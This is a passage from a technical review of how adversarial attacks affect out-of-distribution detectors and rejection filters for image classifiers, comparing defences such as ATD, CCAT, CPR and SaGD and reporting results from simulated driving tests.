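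Larger networks with more training data don't solve the problem. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a large vision transformer trained first on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of photographs, and then on CIFAR-100. The out-of-distribution images came from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ mainly in the objects they show, and people can tell the two apart with an AUROC of about 96%.

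Fort also tested CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. This detector compares the picture's best match among the CIFAR-100 label names with its best match among the CIFAR-10 names. The attack altered only the foreign images, 128 in all, using repeated FGSM steps on each detector's score:

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28 | 27.48 |
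| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP | 94.68 | below 10 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance held up best here, but most of its advantage disappeared when house numbers replaced CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution images. With house numbers, the attack lowered its AUROC from 97.19 to 43.22 and that of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 99.40 to 34.47. Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. With the relative distance, the pair reached an AUROC of 78.64 under attack, while neither network alone exceeded 70. Fort lists the pair's loss as 9.05 points, but the reported AUROCs, 97.69 before the attack and 78.64 under it, differ by 19.05.

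These results depend on whether the attacker alters the image before or after it is enlarged. The transformer needs images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR pictures from 32 by 32 and attacked the enlarged versions, which have 144 times as many pixels. When the attack altered the small originals instead, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 93.11 and the relative Mahalanobis AUROC to 90.13. At 1/255, an attacker who can submit only small images is therefore much weaker than one who can submit full-size photographs.

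### Robust detectors under stronger attacks

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues retested defences such as ALOE with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They argued that earlier studies had used budgets that were too small or had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. For example, the defence OSAD had an AUROC of 81.3 when the attack targeted its classifier, but 54.4 when it targeted the detector.

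Their own method, ATD, trains a separate network to tell normal images from foreign ones. It works on the features of a classifier that has already had adversarial training. A generator supplies artificial foreign features, and the training also includes attacked normal images and attacked photographs of food. The table shows AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of foreign images:

| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Foreign images attacked | Both attacked |
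|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer with MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| ALOE with MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The transformers are the best detectors without an attack and the worst when the attacker alters both kinds of image. ALOE falls well below chance in that test. This version of ALOE was trained at 8/255 and tested on different foreign images, so the attack isn't the only difference from Chen and colleagues' experiment. Even without an attack, its AUROC was about 14 points lower than in their experiment.

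ATD is the only method in the table whose AUROC stays above 50 throughout. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 100 attack steps against it and 10 against the others, so its lead doesn't come from a weaker attack. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC still fell from 87.7 to 55.3 when the attack altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

### Smoothing a finished detector

ALOE and ATD need extra training. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose ROSS, a post-hoc alternative. It adds random noise to 25 copies of a picture and computes an ordinary detector score for each copy. The median of these scores, $m$, is harder to shift than any one score. The scores' typical distance from the median, $s$, measures how unstable the score is, and out-of-distribution images tend to have less stable scores.

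Unlike the formulas earlier in the report, ROSS uses high scores for normal images:

$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}} = \min(q, m) + \max(0, m-q)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

ROSS is the median score, plus a bonus for stability when the score is above the cut-off $q$, a value that 95% of clean images exceed. Without the cut-off, some out-of-distribution images would also get the bonus, because their scores are low but stable.

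On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, ROSS raised the AUROC of the GEN detector from 52.36 to 71.95 when the attack altered normal images, and from 24.07 to 71.62 when it altered foreign ones. At 8/255 the results were 56.85 and 54.32, only slightly better than the 50 expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, no version of ROSS reached 50.

Smoothing also makes detection worse when there is no attack. With the standard amount of noise, about 25 brightness levels, ROSS with GEN has an AUROC of 84.72 on clean CIFAR-10 tests. A quarter of that noise gives 91.15, but the AUROC falls to 18.94 when an attacker alters foreign images at 8/255. Running time is less of a concern, because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together. In Stoica and colleagues' test, this took about 1.2 times as long as the MSP score alone.

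The main attacks targeted the original detector's score, not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS that averaged over the random noise, and found it slightly weaker than the main attacks. An attacker who knows about ROSS can always use the original attack, so the weaker result suggests that the new attack was poorly tuned. ROSS's measured gains may therefore shrink under a better attack.

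### Images that people no longer recognise

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reverses the usual aim of an attack. It changes a picture by at least a set $L_2$ length while keeping the classifier's correct answer:

$$\min_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \ge \epsilon_l$$

At the largest setting on CIFAR-10, $\epsilon_l = 16$, the change has an L2 norm about nine times that of a change of 8/255 in every pixel value. The classifier kept the original label on every image with almost complete confidence. In a pilot, five people recognized 85% of clean images but 8% of images changed at this setting. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

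MSP and the energy score flagged none of these images at a 5% false positive rate. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them on a ResNet-18, but at most half of them on a small vision transformer. Giving the Mahalanobis distance a small weight in the attack reduced detection to almost zero on both networks without reducing the attack's success.

Whether these rejections help is debatable. After the largest changes, a person could no longer label the picture, so the operator would probably want to reject it. But at $\epsilon_l = 1$, people still recognised 88% of the images and the classifier was right about all of them. The Mahalanobis detector on the ResNet-18 rejected every one, so it discarded correct answers.

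### Whether a robust detector removes classification errors

A detector that fully resisted attacks on normal images would be almost useless against ordinary adversarial examples. Suppose it accepts a clean picture $x$ and, to prevent false rejections, also accepts every picture within the budget:

$$u(x) \le \tau \;\Rightarrow\; u(x+\delta) \le \tau \quad \text{for all } \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

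Every adversarial example an attacker can make from $x$ then passes the filter. At a 5% false positive rate, the filter could stop errors only on the 5% of pictures it would have rejected anyway. A detector that perfectly followed Chen and colleagues' definition of membership would behave this way.

Real detectors are less robust than this, but experiments show the same pattern. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked only the classifier that supplies ATD's features, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 62.2%. The detector's AUROC was still 91.8, close to its value without an attack. This is a success for their purpose, because attacked normal images still look more normal than out-of-distribution ones, but it suggests that many of the misclassified images would get past a detector meant to stop wrong answers. When the attack targeted the detector instead, the classifier still labelled 84.7%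 of the images correctly, so most of the resulting rejections would discard a correct answer.

Sehwag and colleagues tested this more directly. They added a "background" label to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to assign that label to adversarially perturbed images from outside CIFAR-10. Training with 5,000 ImageNet images cut the success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The success rate of targeted attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, going from 22.9% to between 21.1% and 24.4%, depending on which outside images were used in training.

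ALOE reduces errors on ordinary adversarial examples, but mostly through its classifier. Under PGD at 1/255, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.0%, compared with 25.4% after normal training. Adversarial training without out-of-distribution images did just as well, at 84.8%. ALOE's detector flagged fewer than 9% of such attacked images.

Resistance to attacks on *foreign* images doesn't create the same conflict, because a system could reject every perturbed foreign image and also any perturbed normal image that the classifier gets wrong. But to catch those normal images, a detector has to respond to small changes, and an attacker may be able to exploit that sensitivity. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of ordinary PGD images on CIFAR-10, while MSP flagged none. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, changing normal and foreign images by 1/255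 was enough to push a Mahalanobis detector's AUROC far below chance.

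## Experiments with classifiers trained to reject

A post-hoc filter uses the scores of a classifier that has already been trained. Some researchers instead train the classifier and its rejection rule together, so that adversarial images that fool the classifier also get scores the filter will flag. This reduces undetected errors, but only moderately in the strongest tests. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of the methods described below failed on 43% of images, compared with 51% for the same network without rejection.

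### Robust error after rejection

Robust error after rejection is the share of images for which at least one allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer that the filter accepts:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta) \ne y_i \;\text{ and }\; u(x_i+\delta) \le \tau\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. This quantity is the undetected misclassification rate $U$ for an attacker who always finds the best perturbation. As before, the threshold $\tau$ must be set to reject a fixed fraction of clean inputs.

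Stutz and colleagues divide by the number of images that can pass the filter in some form, not by all images, so their figures are slightly higher. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) follows Tramèr and also counts a rejected clean image as a failure. Its failure rate exceeds $R(\tau)$ by at most the share of clean images that the filter rejects.

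### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training demands a confident, correct answer everywhere within the perturbation budget and demands nothing beyond it. Stutz and colleagues suspect that the network stays confident just outside the budget, where its answer may be wrong. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. Each training step works as follows:

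1. Take a batch of labelled images and leave half of them unaltered.
2. For each of the others, use PGD to find the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that gives the highest probability to any wrong label.
3. Compute a weight that shrinks as the perturbation grows, with $\rho = 10$:

$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

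4. Give the correct label a target probability of $\lambda$ and spread the remaining $1 - \lambda$ evenly over all $K$ labels, including the correct one.
5. Adjust the network to bring its probabilities closer to these targets on the attacked images, and closer to the correct labels on the unaltered ones.

After training, MSP serves as the filter, with the 1% limit on clean rejections mentioned earlier.

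With ten labels, the target for the correct label falls to 41% at a tenth of the budget and to about 10%, the level of random guessing, at half the budget. Because the targets level off well before the edge of the budget, training does not encourage the network to become confident again beyond it. Stutz and colleagues illustrated this by blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. A network with ordinary adversarial training was confident throughout, while the CCAT network was confident only near the two ends.

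CCAT also reduces accuracy on clean images less than ordinary adversarial training does. If two images with different labels lie close together, ordinary adversarial training can train the classifier to give two contradictory, confident answers at the same point, whereas CCAT trains it to be unsure there. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with CCAT mislabelled 10.1% of clean images before rejection, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images and 8.3% for normal training.

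### Results by type of attack

Stutz and colleagues attacked CCAT by maximising the probability of a wrong label, which also helps the image pass the MSP filter. They ran several attacks with many restarts and kept the worst result for each image. The table gives their version of robust error after rejection for ordinary adversarial training (AT) and CCAT, both trained at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photos.

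| Attack | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $L_2$, length 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $L_1$, total change of 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| $L_0$, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border of 3 pixels, any change | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
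| Random noise made to look confident (share accepted) | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

CCAT's main advantage is against kinds of attack absent from its training. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training at the perturbation budget used in training and barely better at twice that budget. A larger network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also rewards stable predictions, had a robust error of 43.5% at the training budget.

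The same experiment included a Mahalanobis detector on a normally trained network. With the same limit on clean rejections, its robust error at 0.03 was 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.0% on SVHN, although none of the attacks targeted its score. Like some other detectors, it handled adversarial examples badly but foreign images well, accepting only 2.4% of the noise images on CIFAR-10.

The gap between single and combined attacks suggests that CCAT's own robust error figures are too low. On SVHN, the best single attack on CCAT produced a robust error of 23.6%, but all the attacks together reached 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. CCAT's larger gap shows that different attacks succeeded on different images, so a better attack may well succeed on more of them.

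### Learning to predict the classifier's mistakes

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that a filter should reject misclassified images rather than adversarial ones, because an adversarially trained classifier gets more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images right. They start from true confidence, their term for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. When the classifier's top probability is above one half, the true confidence is above one half if the answer is right and below one half if it is wrong.

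An operator doesn't know the correct label, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network $A(x)$, with values from 0 to 1, to estimate the ratio of true confidence to top probability. Their score, where high values mean that the answer is probably right, is

$$\text{R-Con}(x) = A(x) \cdot \max_k p_k(x)$$

They prove that if $A$ is within $\xi/2$ of the true ratio and the top probability exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$, the score is above one half for right answers and below it for wrong ones. For example, suppose $\xi$ is 0.5 and the top probability is 0.7. If the answer is right, the ratio is 1, so $A$ is at least 0.75 and the score is at least 0.525. If the answer is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 0.3, so the ratio is at most 0.43, $A$ is at most 0.68 and the score is at most 0.475.

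The theorem doesn't protect against an attacker who finds images where $A$ is badly wrong. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial images met the theorem's conditions, and they used the score alone in their main comparisons.

Those comparisons report the accuracy of accepted answers at a threshold that rejects 5% of correct ones. Under PGD with 100 steps at 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 57.3% on CIFAR-10 when filtered by confidence and 58.2% when filtered by the new score. In a shorter PGD test, the network with the new score labelled 54.4% of attacked images correctly before rejection, and 58.4% of its accepted answers were correct. If the threshold rejects 5% of the correct answers on the attacked images themselves, undetected errors fall from 45.6% to about 36.8% of all images, while correct answers on 2.7% of all images are also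 rejected. Rejecting the same number of images at random would reduce undetected errors to 40.4%.

Post-hoc feature detectors did much worse on this network. Pang and colleagues measured how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones under PGD at 8/255. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 46.1, local intrinsic dimensionality 66.0, confidence 76.8 and their own score 77.6. They attribute the poor results to the irregular features of adversarially trained networks, which don't form the neat clusters that the Mahalanobis detector relies on. An operator therefore can't expect a Mahalanobis filter to work well on an adversarially trained network.

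Pang and colleagues also tested detector-aware attacks. Fooling the classifier alone took an average change of 15 brightness levels per pixel value, and fooling both the classifier and the detector took 38.6. But they counted an attack as successful only if the image scored above the median training image. A filter that accepts most clean images is much easier to pass, so this comparison overstates the protection such a filter would give.

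### Rejecting images near the decision boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, proposed rejecting every input within a certain distance of an adversarially trained classifier's decision boundary, as in Tramèr's reverse construction. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues turned this idea into a practical filter called CPR, which runs a small PGD attack on each input and rejects the input if the attack changes the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten steps within a radius of about 1.4/255, chosen to reject about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

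The attacker must now push an image at least 1.4/255 past the boundary, which leaves 6.6/255 of an 8/255 budget for reaching it. But the attacker can more easily cause a rejection, by pushing an image towards the boundary without crossing it.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore let the cost of a rejection depend on the size of the perturbation. Rejecting a barely altered image is a serious failure, because the classifier should be able to label it, while rejecting a heavily altered one may be the best available choice. Their measure $R(\alpha)$ counts an image as a failure in either of two cases:

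- some perturbation up to $\alpha\epsilon$ leads to a rejection or a wrong answer;
- some perturbation up to $\epsilon$ leads to an accepted wrong answer.

At $\alpha = 0$ rejections matter only on clean images, and at $\alpha = 1$ every rejection counts as an error. For two labels, they prove that a filter which rejects everything within $\delta\epsilon$ of the boundary has an $R(\alpha)$ no higher than the classifier's ordinary robust error at a budget of

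$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\; (1-\delta)\epsilon\}$$

A wider rejection zone protects against large perturbations but also rejects more images with small ones. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove a related trade-off for classifiers with two labels, which can become more robust only by performing worse on unattacked data, whatever inputs they abstain on.

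### Certified rejection

All the robust errors above come from attacks that researchers happened to try. A certified method instead proves that no perturbation within the budget can produce an accepted wrong answer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes how this works with an extra "abstain" label $a$, an approach that Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter introduced. For an image with correct label $y$, the network is safe against a wrong label $k$ if

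$$\max\left(z_y(x+\delta),\, z_a(x+\delta)\right) > z_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{for all } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

If this holds for every wrong label, the system always answers correctly or abstains. Interval bound propagation checks this by computing lower and upper bounds on each number in the network, layer by layer. These bounds are usually wider than the range of values the network can actually reach, so the check may fail on an image that is safe.

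Training combines three losses: one for correct answers under attack, one that accepts either a correct answer or an abstention, and one for correct answers on clean images. The clean-image loss is essential because a network that always abstained would satisfy the safety condition on every image. Certification doesn't limit how often an attacker can force an abstention. Several methods described below score higher in tests than the 37% proven for the certified detector in Tramèr's comparison, but no later attack within the budget covered by the certificate can lower that 37%.

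### Stronger retests

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues tested several methods with attacks designed for each, including attacks that try every wrong label with several step sizes. The table gives the failure rates on CIFAR-10. An image counts as a failure if the attack gets a wrong answer accepted or if the filter rejects the clean version. The clean rejections in the second column include images that the classifier would have mislabelled.

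| Method | Clean images rejected | Failures at 8/255 | Failures at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial training with confidence filter | 13.0% | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 9.6% | 43.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 51.3% | 84.8% |
| TRADES with confidence filter | 9.6% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| TRADES with CPR | 9.6% | 42.9% | 78.1% |
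| CCAT | 9.1% | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Pang and colleagues' score | 12.1% | 51.2% | 88.7% |
| Extra abstain label, not certified | 2.1% | 53.3% | 90.5% |

In the retest, CCAT lost most of its apparent advantage at larger budgets. On SVHN at 16/255, its failure rate was 94.5%, compared with 88.2% for adversarial training with a confidence filter. Subtracting all of CCAT's clean rejections still leaves about 87% of images as accepted errors, whereas Stutz and colleagues found 53.1% at almost the same budget. The retest used newly trained networks, but its threshold allowed more clean rejections, which should have helped CCAT. On MNIST, CCAT kept a clear benefit at a budget of 0.4, with a failure rate of 24.5%, compared with 100% for adversarial training.

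These retests covered only $L_\infty$ attacks, so they don't test CCAT's results for other norms. Pang and colleagues did try an $L_2$ attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations a quarter as long as those Stutz and colleagues used. CCAT's accepted answers were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% for adversarial training with a confidence filter.

Pang and colleagues also ran a stronger $L_\infty$ attack, aimed at each wrong label in turn. It lowered the accuracy of CCAT's accepted answers from 51.7% to 34.2%. For CARL, in which Laidlaw and Feizi train the classifier together with the region where it abstains, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 46.2%. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) penalizes the classifier by a fixed amount for each rejection during training, and its accuracy fell from 36.0% to 32.5%. Pang and colleagues' own method reached 56.2% under this attack, but in the table above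 it does no better than a plain confidence filter at 8/255.

The network with the extra abstain label rarely abstained, rejecting 2.1% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN or MNIST. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues trained this network with PGD instead of interval bounds, so its results don't reflect the certified version.

CPR has the best results, but its designers also designed the attacks aimed specifically at it. With adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.7% under standard AutoAttack and 56.7% under its designers' own attacks. CPR also needs ten extra gradient computations for every image.

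### How many correct answers a filter gives up

An attacker can make CCAT reject an image by changing it very slightly. In the retests by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues on MNIST, for 99.3% of digits, some change of 0.02 or less made CCAT reject the image. This follows from its training, which lowers the target for the correct label to 55% at a change of 0.02, a fifteenth of the training budget.

CPR tolerates small changes much better, but an attacker allowed larger changes can still force rejections. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the TRADES classifier alone withstood attack on 89.3% of digits. With CPR, the attacker could get all but 0.4% of digits misclassified or rejected. So for at least 88.9% of digits, the attacker couldn't fool the classifier but could make the filter reject the digit. On CIFAR-10 the loss was small, from 47.6% to 44.4% with ordinary adversarial training. The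 guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of loss either.

### The case for keeping attacked images

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that flagging attacked images of familiar objects as out-of-distribution is simply a false alarm. ALOE and ATD, the robust detectors described earlier, have a similar aim. Li and colleagues call their method SaGD and combine three techniques:

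- The network learns features on two curved surfaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, which group the images of each class together.
- It trains on images from Jitter, an attack that rescales the logits, adds noise to its loss and reduces the perturbation once it succeeds.
- Sharpness-aware training looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change to them. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, and uses the gradient from there to update them.

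A nearest-neighbour distance then separates familiar images from foreign ones. The test had six conditions: no attack, and five attacks at 8/255 on both familiar and foreign images. The table gives AUROCs for separating CIFAR-10 from foreign images, averaged over six foreign datasets:

| Detector | No attack | PGD | Jitter | FAB | FGSM | C&W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.84 | 73.58 | 74.83 | 73.57 | 73.55 | 72.53 | 77.48 |
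| ATD | 94.15 | 79.63 | 87.60 | 92.38 | 90.70 | 79.69 | 87.36 |
| SaGD | 95.77 | 94.70 | 95.05 | 94.68 | 92.99 | 95.80 | 94.83 |

SaGD's results hardly change under attack, and unlike ATD it needs no extra set of foreign images for training. But the attacks probably didn't target its score, since a successful attack on the detector would lower its AUROC. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, the AUROC was slightly higher under four of the five attacks than without one. Li and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's version of PGD on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC rose from 94.18 with 100 steps to 94.50 with 1,000. An attack on SaGD's own score could sharply reduce its results, as happened with OSAD in the tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues.

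The main results also leave out how often the classifier labels the attacked images correctly, although the argument for keeping them depends on it. Kato and colleagues give each rejection a fixed cost. If that cost is a fraction $c$ of the cost of an error, keeping an image is better than rejecting it only when its chance of being misclassified is below $c$. In the retests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks fooled the adversarially trained classifier on 52.4% of images. An operator who can't tell which answers are wrong should then reject all the attacked images unless a rejection costs more than about half as much as an error. In the ALOE experiments at 1/255, adversarial training reached 84.8% accuracy, so keeping the attacked images is better once a rejection costs more than about 15% as much as an error.

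## Studies of whole systems and of data other than photographs

The effect of rejecting an input depends on what the rest of the system does next. A hospital can pass a rejected scan to a radiologist, but a moving car must still be controlled after its system rejects a camera image. Some researchers have therefore tested the classifier and its filter together, including in simulated cars. Others have tested detectors on medical scans, where standard attacks are much easier to detect than on photographs.

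### Safety monitors

Engineers who build safety-critical systems call a filter of this kind a safety monitor. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three of them on LeNet, a small early image network, using CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. One monitor rebuilds each picture and flags those it rebuilds badly. Another, outside-the-box, records the range of the network's internal values on training pictures and flags pictures that fall outside it. The third is ODIN. The table shows how many pictures each monitor flagged when the attack was FGSM:

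| Monitor | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | Traffic signs, attacked | Traffic signs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | 71% | 89% | 41% | 22% |
| Outside-the-box | 84% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| ODIN | 19% | 14% | 98% | 92% |

On CIFAR-10, the first two monitors flagged clean pictures more often than attacked ones, so random rejection would have worked better. Only the rebuilding monitor on traffic signs clearly beat chance, and it still rejected more than a fifth of clean signs. These figures count how many attacked pictures were flagged, so they don't measure how many errors the monitors prevented.

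The false positive rates also look unreliable. The rebuilding monitor flagged no clean traffic signs in a test with added snow, 22% in the FGSM test and 93% in a test with added fog. Snow and fog don't alter the clean signs, so the monitor's settings probably differed between tests. The results are stronger evidence that these monitors are hard to calibrate than that their scores are uninformative.

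Ferreira and colleagues measured how adding a monitor affected the whole system on clean pictures, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every answer is right and about 0 for guessing. On traffic signs, LeNet alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. Even the fastest monitor, ODIN, took about 25 milliseconds per picture, while LeNet, a small network, took less than one.

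### Detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors

The simulated perfect detector of Guérin and colleagues loses more correct answers when the attack fails more often. Lorenz and colleagues found that FGSM succeeded 59% of the time on CIFAR-10. At that rate, such a detector would lose 41 correct answers for every 59 errors it removed. Rejecting pictures with ordinary changes can lose an even larger share of correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures, their classifier still labelled 80% correctly, so rejecting them all would lose four correct answers for each error removed.

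They also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance, MSP and the energy score. Engineers can use the same scores to detect OOD inputs or errors, and only the evaluation differs. Across 54 tests, 18 of them with attacked pictures, the ranking of the monitors changed with the goal. Outside-the-box caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs. An operator who chooses a monitor by its OOD results may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

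A simple version of the outside-the-box monitor caught 75% of errors on average, and 68% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Leaving misclassified pictures out of the data used to build the monitor raised the share of errors caught to 77% and barely changed the share of rejected answers that were wrong.

Those results don't show how to choose a threshold before an attack happens. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) set thresholds for 24 monitors using four kinds of data: clean pictures alone, and clean pictures combined with examples of the coming threat, of eight other threats, or of both. The threats included FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, as well as blurred pictures and unfamiliar objects. They judged each threshold by how well it separated the classifier's errors from its correct answers.

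Examples of the threat the system would later face gave the best thresholds. When those weren't available, clean pictures alone generally worked at least as well as clean pictures mixed with examples of other threats. So an operator can't prepare for an unknown attack just by collecting examples of many others. The results combine all nine threats, so they don't show whether this holds for PGD or DeepFool individually.

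Dang and colleagues also found that the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct answers, did worse than one chosen to maximise

$$g = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{err}} \times (1 - f_{\mathrm{cor}})}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{err}}$ is the share of errors flagged and $f_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is the share of correct answers flagged. But this measure tolerates many lost answers. A filter that flags 60% of errors and 30% of correct answers scores 0.65, while one that flags 13% and 5% scores 0.35. The first is better only if the operator can afford to lose 30% of correct answers.

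### Detection in simulated driving

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested two detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One rebuilds each camera picture several times with random variation and measures the error. The other uses a network trained to map ordinary pictures close to a single point, and measures how far each new picture falls from that point. Both detectors convert their score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of clean pictures held back from training.

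A single odd picture, such as one with an unfamiliar road sign, can have a small p-value without any danger. The detectors therefore combine $N$ p-values, often ten, into one number:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon - 1}\, d\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a variable of integration, not a perturbation budget. $M$ is about 0.2 if all ten p-values are 0.5, and about 180 million if all ten are 0.01. One small p-value among ordinary ones has much less effect.

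In the first test, a car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h while simulated rain increased. The rain changed the image but not the road's grip. In one run, the network that estimates distance was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. With the best settings, the detectors raised an alarm in all 92 runs with unusually heavy rain and in none of the 108 others. The average delay at these settings was 0.7 to 1.0 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels about 17 to 25 metres.

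The second test used an attack that paints two black lines on the road to steer a self-driving car off course. The detectors flagged all 105 attacked runs, of which 69 ended in a crash. The car did not crash in the other 36, so stopping it would have been unnecessary. Cai and Koutsoukos report neither a delay nor a false alarm rate for this test. Without the false alarm rate, catching every attack is weak evidence. They also leave open whether an attacker could fool the driving network and the detector at the same time.

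The alarms did not change the outcome of any run in either test. In the rain test, the simulation stopped when the alarm sounded, and in the attack test, the detectors were not connected to the car's controls. An alarm can come within a second of heavy rain, but the experiments did not test whether the car could then have avoided the crash.

### Later driving studies

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compares three attacks on the cameras of simulated cars. The first blurs the picture, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second adds coloured strips, imitating electromagnetic interference. The third makes small changes to the picture that cause object detectors to report objects that aren't there (ghost objects). The attacker had no access to the driving system.

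Continuous blur cut one driving system's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only every eleventh picture, about twice a second, still cut it to 36. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence.

Two OOD detectors based on kernel PCA, which models how the features of clean pictures vary, recognised every blurred picture. But they couldn't tell clean pictures, ghost objects and coloured strips apart, and labelled nearly all of these as interference. As in the experiments on photographs, how a detector handled large visible changes didn't predict how it handled small ones.

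AD², Sahu and colleagues' proposed detector, classified all 4,450 test examples correctly. It compares views across three cameras and two successive moments, which an attacker may find hard to keep consistent. However, its training data included the same three attacks as the test, so the result shows only that it recognises known attacks on a new route. Whether it would flag an unfamiliar attack was not tested.

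Some attacks also did no measurable harm. A second driving system scored 74 without an attack and 100 under several of the coloured-strip attacks. It got the lower score because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. These differences probably reflect chance events on the road. A car that stopped at every alarm would not have completed those successful drives. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leave this to future work.

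In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker targets cars that share sensor data by falsifying the position of another vehicle. The attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 simulated roads and dangerously late braking in 4 of 10 other runs. The defence, PoseGuard, flagged all 22 runs, including the nine in which the attack failed. As in the painted-line test, the defence detected more attacks than there were errors for a filter to prevent.

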